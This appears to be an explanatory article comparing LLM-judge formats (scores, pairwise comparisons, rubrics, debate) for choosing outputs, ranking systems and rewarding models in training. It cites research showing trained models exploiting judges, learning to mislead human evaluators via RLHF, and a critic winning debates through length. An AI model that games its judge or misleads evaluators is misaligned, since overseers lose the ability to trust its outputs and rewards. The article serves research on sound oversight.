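Comparing all the answers in a group quickly becomes expensive. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a cheaper alternative that picks one answer at random and compares every other answer with it. Judging each pair in both orders to offset position bias requires these numbers of verdicts:

| Answers in the group | Separate scores | Comparisons with one answer | All comparisons |
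|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 30 | 240 |
| 64 | 64 | 126 | 4,032 |

*ArenaRL* treats the full tournament as the reference and measures how closely designs with fewer comparisons reproduce its ranking. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which also deals with generated images, points out that such designs make an answer's reward depend on which other answers it was compared with. For example, if the randomly chosen answer is very poor, nearly every other answer beats it, so the verdicts provide little information about which is best.

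*Think Before You Score* also reports that judges, especially smaller ones, often changed their verdicts when the order of the images changed. It therefore scores each image separately when training the image generator, which also avoids running a tournament on every prompt. It still includes comparisons in the reward model's own training so that the model learns to distinguish similar images.

### Rubrics and the missing zero

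Some developers use rubrics as rewards, so an answer's reward is the number of points it earns. As with grading mathematical proofs, this works best when the rubric's items are specific enough for an LLM judge to check reliably.

More detailed scores don't always make a better reward model. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict five qualities, including correctness and verbosity, it reached 92.4% on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0% of a model trained to predict only helpfulness. The five qualities were broad, so a good rubric with specific requirements for each prompt could do better.

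A rubric has a meaningful zero, but GRPO removes it. Suppose four answers to a medical question all give dangerous advice and get 1, 2, 2 and 3 points out of 10. Four good answers to another question get 7, 8, 8 and 9. The advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41 in both groups, so training encourages the least dangerous answer as strongly as the best good one. If every answer fails the same safety requirement, that requirement has no effect on the advantages.

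## Choosing a judgment format for oversight

Some decisions need only a ranking of the outputs, while others need a pass mark. The table gives a starting point for each of the four main uses of a judge and the error most likely to do damage.

| Decision | Format to start with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one of several answers to a prompt | Separate scores, then direct comparison of the leaders | A polished wrong answer wins |
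| Rank systems | Comparisons pooled over many prompts and opponents | A bias that all the judges share looks like a difference in quality |
| Reward a model in training | Separate scores from the most accurate judge available | The model learns to exploit the judge |
| Accept or reject an output | An absolute verdict based on a rubric or reference | The judge accepts bad outputs |

When a system picks among answers to one prompt, scores often tie, and comparisons take more compute. In Landesberg's test, with four answers and equal token budgets, scoring led to better picks than comparing, but GPT-5 could order most of the pairs it had scored equally. A reasonable compromise is to score every answer and compare only those at the top. The drawback is that a good answer with a low score is never compared.

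Comparisons are better suited to ranking systems, because random errors average out over many prompts. Braun and Forell (2026), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, suggest treating systems less than 50 Elo points apart as practically tied and a gap of more than 150 as a strong difference. These gaps correspond to win rates of 57% and 70%. The rule doesn't account for how many comparisons a rating is based on, so a developer also needs a margin of error. In a ranking, a dangerous answer and a clumsy one each count as one loss, so the developer also needs to count severe failures separately.

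In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that training took about six times as long when the judge compared all the answers in a group instead of scoring each one, and that models learned to exploit judges in both formats. GRPO measures even an absolute score against the group's average, so an unsafe answer can get a positive advantage if the other answers score lower. A developer therefore has to enforce safety requirements separately, for example by never giving an unsafe answer a positive advantage.

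A pass mark requires an absolute judgment, and the share of accepted outputs that are bad depends on how common bad outputs are to begin with. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. If 5% of all outputs are bad, about 1% of the accepted ones are bad. With the same judge, if 30% of all outputs are bad, about 8% of the accepted ones are.

Comparisons can still help train a judge that gives absolute verdicts. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a small judge that checks a system's steps one at a time. Adding comparisons built from the same training examples raised its score by 2.5 points, to 90.4, on a measure that weights passes and failures equally. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains a judge to apply a rubric to one answer at a time, using data on which of two answers people preferred.

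### Combining the formats

A judge can compare an output with a fixed reference answer and still give an absolute verdict. If the task has a right answer, the judge only has to decide whether the output's answer is equivalent to the reference. Even then, moderate differences in judge accuracy can greatly affect training. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* tested judges on 168 difficult cases with mathematical expressions as answers. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on 95% of them, and a small model trained for the task agreed on 83%. The researchers then used each judge to reward the same language model in training. The model's average benchmark score rose from 13.3% to 31.8% with GPT-OSS-120B, but fell to 9.5% with the small judge.

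For open-ended tasks, a developer can compare every output with one baseline answer. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a prompt for this kind of comparison, which tells the judge that one of the two answers is a high-quality reference. Hiding that label would be safer, because the label could bias the judge toward the reference. If the bias were equally strong against every output, their order wouldn't change, but each output would need to be better to pass.

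A comparison can have more than two verdicts. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) lists ties, "unclear" and degrees of preference among the options. An "unclear" verdict separates pairs the judge can't assess from pairs it rates as equal, so a developer can send the unclear pairs to a person or a stronger judge. Replacing "tie" with "both acceptable" and "both unacceptable" would restore some information about absolute quality.

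Judging a pair of outputs in both orders offsets position bias, but the two verdicts sometimes conflict. Verdicts from several judges can conflict too. Braun and Forell use five LLM judges and let the developer choose how many must agree. If three prefer A and two prefer B, A wins under a simple majority, but the pair is a draw if 75% must agree. Their alternative counts each verdict separately, so A gets a small advantage. This keeps more of the information, but none of these rules helps if all five judges favor answers just for being long.

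Another combination is to show the judge two answers and ask it to score each one. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* does this for open-ended tasks, with scores from 0 to 10, and averages each answer's scores over all the pairs it appears in. The judge sees the alternatives and can report how far apart they are, but it has to read every pair.

### How exam boards get a standard from comparisons

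Comparisons lack a zero point, but including items of known quality can provide one. Exam boards face this problem every year, because 62 marks on a hard paper may deserve a higher grade than 62 on an easy one.

Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Research Matters* (2022) describes how the English exam board OCR tested a solution. Examiners saw one script from this year and one from last year, with the marks removed, and chose the better one. Let $x$ be this year's mark minus last year's. In its simplest form, the analysis fits a curve to the examiners' choices:

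$$P(\text{this year's script wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bx)}}$$

The scripts are equally good when this probability is 50%, which happens at $x = -a/b$. If $a$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.1, then $x$ is −3, so a script with 59 marks this year is as good as one with 62 last year. If 62 was the boundary for a grade B, the new boundary is 59.

Most scripts in this design appear in only one comparison, because the researchers need to know how the two exam papers relate, not how good each script is. OCR's pilots used about 300 comparisons each and were about as precise as earlier studies by the exams regulator, Ofqual, which averaged more than 1,000. Simulations in the same issue suggest that the result holds even when some of the original marks are wrong, provided there are enough comparisons.

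Across 13 pilots, some of which used rankings of several scripts, the estimated boundaries differed from the official ones by an average of −1% of the available marks, and by up to 8%. This is weaker support than it seems, because none of the 36 official boundaries had moved by more than 3 marks since the previous exam. Keeping the old boundaries would have been more accurate than the worst estimates, which were about 6 marks off. The official boundaries are also an imperfect test, because exam boards normally set them to keep the national distribution of grades fairly stable.

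A developer could apply the method to chatbots by having experts find several answers to each prompt that only just pass. A new output would meet the standard if it beat these answers at least half the time. Exam judges have to allow for one paper being harder than the other, but the developer would not, because all the answers are to the same prompt. A more serious problem is that an output could beat a borderline answer on clarity and detail while containing a dangerous error. The developer would still need a rule that any output with such an error fails, however well it does in the comparisons.

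### What it costs to judge eight outputs

The table shows four ways to judge eight outputs to the same prompt. Each comparison takes two calls, one for each order of the two outputs, and the judge reads both outputs in each call.

| Schedule | Judge calls | Outputs read |
|---|---|---|
| Score each output | 8 | 8 |
| Knockout tournament | 14 | 28 |
| Compare each output with a baseline | 16 | 32 |
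| Compare all pairs | 56 | 112 |

Scoring is cheapest, but it gives up the chance to notice differences that appear only side by side, and close outputs often tie.

A knockout among eight outputs takes seven matches over three rounds. It finds a winner but says little about how the rest rank. One wrong verdict can eliminate the best output. If the judge picks the better output in 80% of matches, the best of the eight wins all three of its matches only 51% of the time. The developer also needs a rule for matches in which the judge picks a different winner when the two outputs are shown in the opposite order. The rounds have to run one after another, which slows training.

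Comparing each output with a baseline shows whether it is better than a known standard, but doesn't compare the outputs with one another. If eight outputs each get two comparisons, each can win zero, one or two, so at least three outputs must tie. Graded verdicts or the judge's probabilities would separate some of the tied outputs.

Comparing all pairs gives the fullest ranking and limits the damage from any one mistake, but it takes seven times as many calls as scoring and requires the judge to read 14 times as many outputs. With five judges, as in Braun and Forell's method, the total is 280 calls.

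Scoring all eight outputs and then comparing each pair of the top three in both orders takes 8 + 6 = 14 calls, the same number as a knockout tournament. However, the judge reads only 20 outputs and compares the winner directly with the other two top scorers.

### An audit before relying on a judge

A developer can find many of a judge's faults before using it by testing it on a sample of outputs whose quality is known. The sample should come from the system the judge will assess, and experts or automatic checks should supply the correct verdicts. If the judge will enforce a pass mark, the sample also needs plenty of bad outputs. A judge that accepts none of 100 bad outputs could still have a true acceptance rate of about 3% for such outputs, because a judge with that rate would reject all 100 roughly 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$).

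For some prompts, the sample should include several answers that are close in quality. Obviously bad answers make a judge look better than it is, as Landesberg found when adding one to each prompt's set of answers. Close answers let the developer measure how often the best score is a tie and whether the judge can order answers to the same prompt. To measure ordering, the developer subtracts each prompt's average judge score from the judge's scores, does the same with the correct scores, and calculates the correlation between the two sets of differences. For comparisons, the equivalent is accuracy on close pairs shown in both orders.

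The last part is a distractor test. The developer rewrites the worse answer in each pair to sound more assertive or elaborate without improving it, then compares the judge's accuracy before and after. A neutral rewrite serves as a control. Some answers should also get a small change that does matter, such as a wrong dose in medical advice, because a judge that ignores every edit would pass the distractor test.

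Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, provides evidence that a judge's accuracy is worth measuring before it is used in training. Wang trained two small language models on school mathematics problems, with rewards from LLM judges that didn't see the correct answers. The judges accepted more and more solutions, but the models' average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. In the worst case, a model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong solutions before training tended to be less easily fooled, with a correlation of −0.69 across 12 model-judge pairs.

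A judge that does well in an audit before training may still perform poorly during training. Liu and colleagues found that judges' agreement with a stronger model on a fixed test poorly predicted how well they worked as rewards. The developer therefore has to repeat the audit during training with the model's latest outputs, and again whenever the judge changes.

### When the judge can't check the answers

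The hardest case for oversight is a judge that can't tell whether either answer is right. Comparison may then make matters worse. Suppose the judge's impression of an output depends on its quality, $q$, and its persuasiveness, $s$. Let $v$ be the share of any difference in quality that the judge can detect, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the random error. In Thurstone's model,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{v(q_A - q_B) + (s_A - s_B)}{\tau}\right)$$

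If A is better by 1 point and B is more persuasive by 0.3, the noise levels from the earlier statistical example give these chances of choosing A:

| | Separate scores ($\tau = 0.71$) | Direct comparison ($\tau = 0.40$) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge detects half the difference in quality | 61% | 69% |
| Judge detects none of it | 34% | 23% |

Comparison helps the judge that can detect some of the difference. For the other judge, it only makes the verdict follow persuasiveness more closely.

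A weak judge can still do well if good answers also look better. In *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026), which treated a stronger LLM's verdicts as correct, small judges did little better than chance when they assessed pieces of reasoning one at a time, but were more reliable when they compared them. However, training rewards whatever persuades the judge, so it can produce answers that look better without being better.

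*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) was an early demonstration of this with human judges. A small language model was trained to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model trained on Arena's comparisons. People then had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. They approved 9.4 percentage points more answers from the trained model than from the original, although it was hardly more accurate. They accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%. Training with a reward model based on human judgments of this specific task had almost the same effect.

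Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested comparison directly in this setting. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Flash Lite, as the judge. When the judge assessed one solution at a time, its approval kept rising even after the solutions started getting worse. The researchers hoped that showing the judge two solutions at once would help, since a correct solution might expose the mistake in a wrong one. Instead, the model learned to exploit the judge faster, even though both methods used the same number of judgments. The judge was choosing solutions for reasons other than correctness. The experiment was preliminary, but its result is what the calculation above would predict.

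Debate did help. A second copy of the model, trained as a critic, argued against each solution, and the judge then decided whether the solution was right. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when correct answers determined the reward. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. In this kind of debate, the judge makes an absolute judgment of one solution rather than choosing between two. The critic helps it find the solution's faults, which means a higher $v$ in the formula.

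The critic can exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. The limit also makes subtle errors harder to explain.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge assess answers to programming and logic problems. With a critic, judges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In those three, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In each of these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage and the judge checked less. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking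 in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. A single critique worked as well as a longer debate, so a developer can get most of the benefit with one extra call for the critic.

Very weak judges may not be able to follow a debate between two stronger models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models resolve their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This method worked 6.3% better than debate for the weakest judges but 2.8–3.7% worse for stronger ones.

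Debate can also help people judge more accurately, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, then read a debate in which one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended each statement. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. They started below 50% because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. The gain is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. Accuracy didn't improve when only one side was argued. Results for LLM judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

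Before using a critic, a developer should therefore add two checks to the audit: whether the critic recognizes errors better than the judge, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Both checks need tasks with known answers. For research plans or long reports, where nobody may know the right verdict, the developer can insert errors that experts have confirmed and measure how many the judge catches with the critic's help. A judge that misses these errors is unlikely to catch subtler ones, and having it compare two reports would not make up for that.
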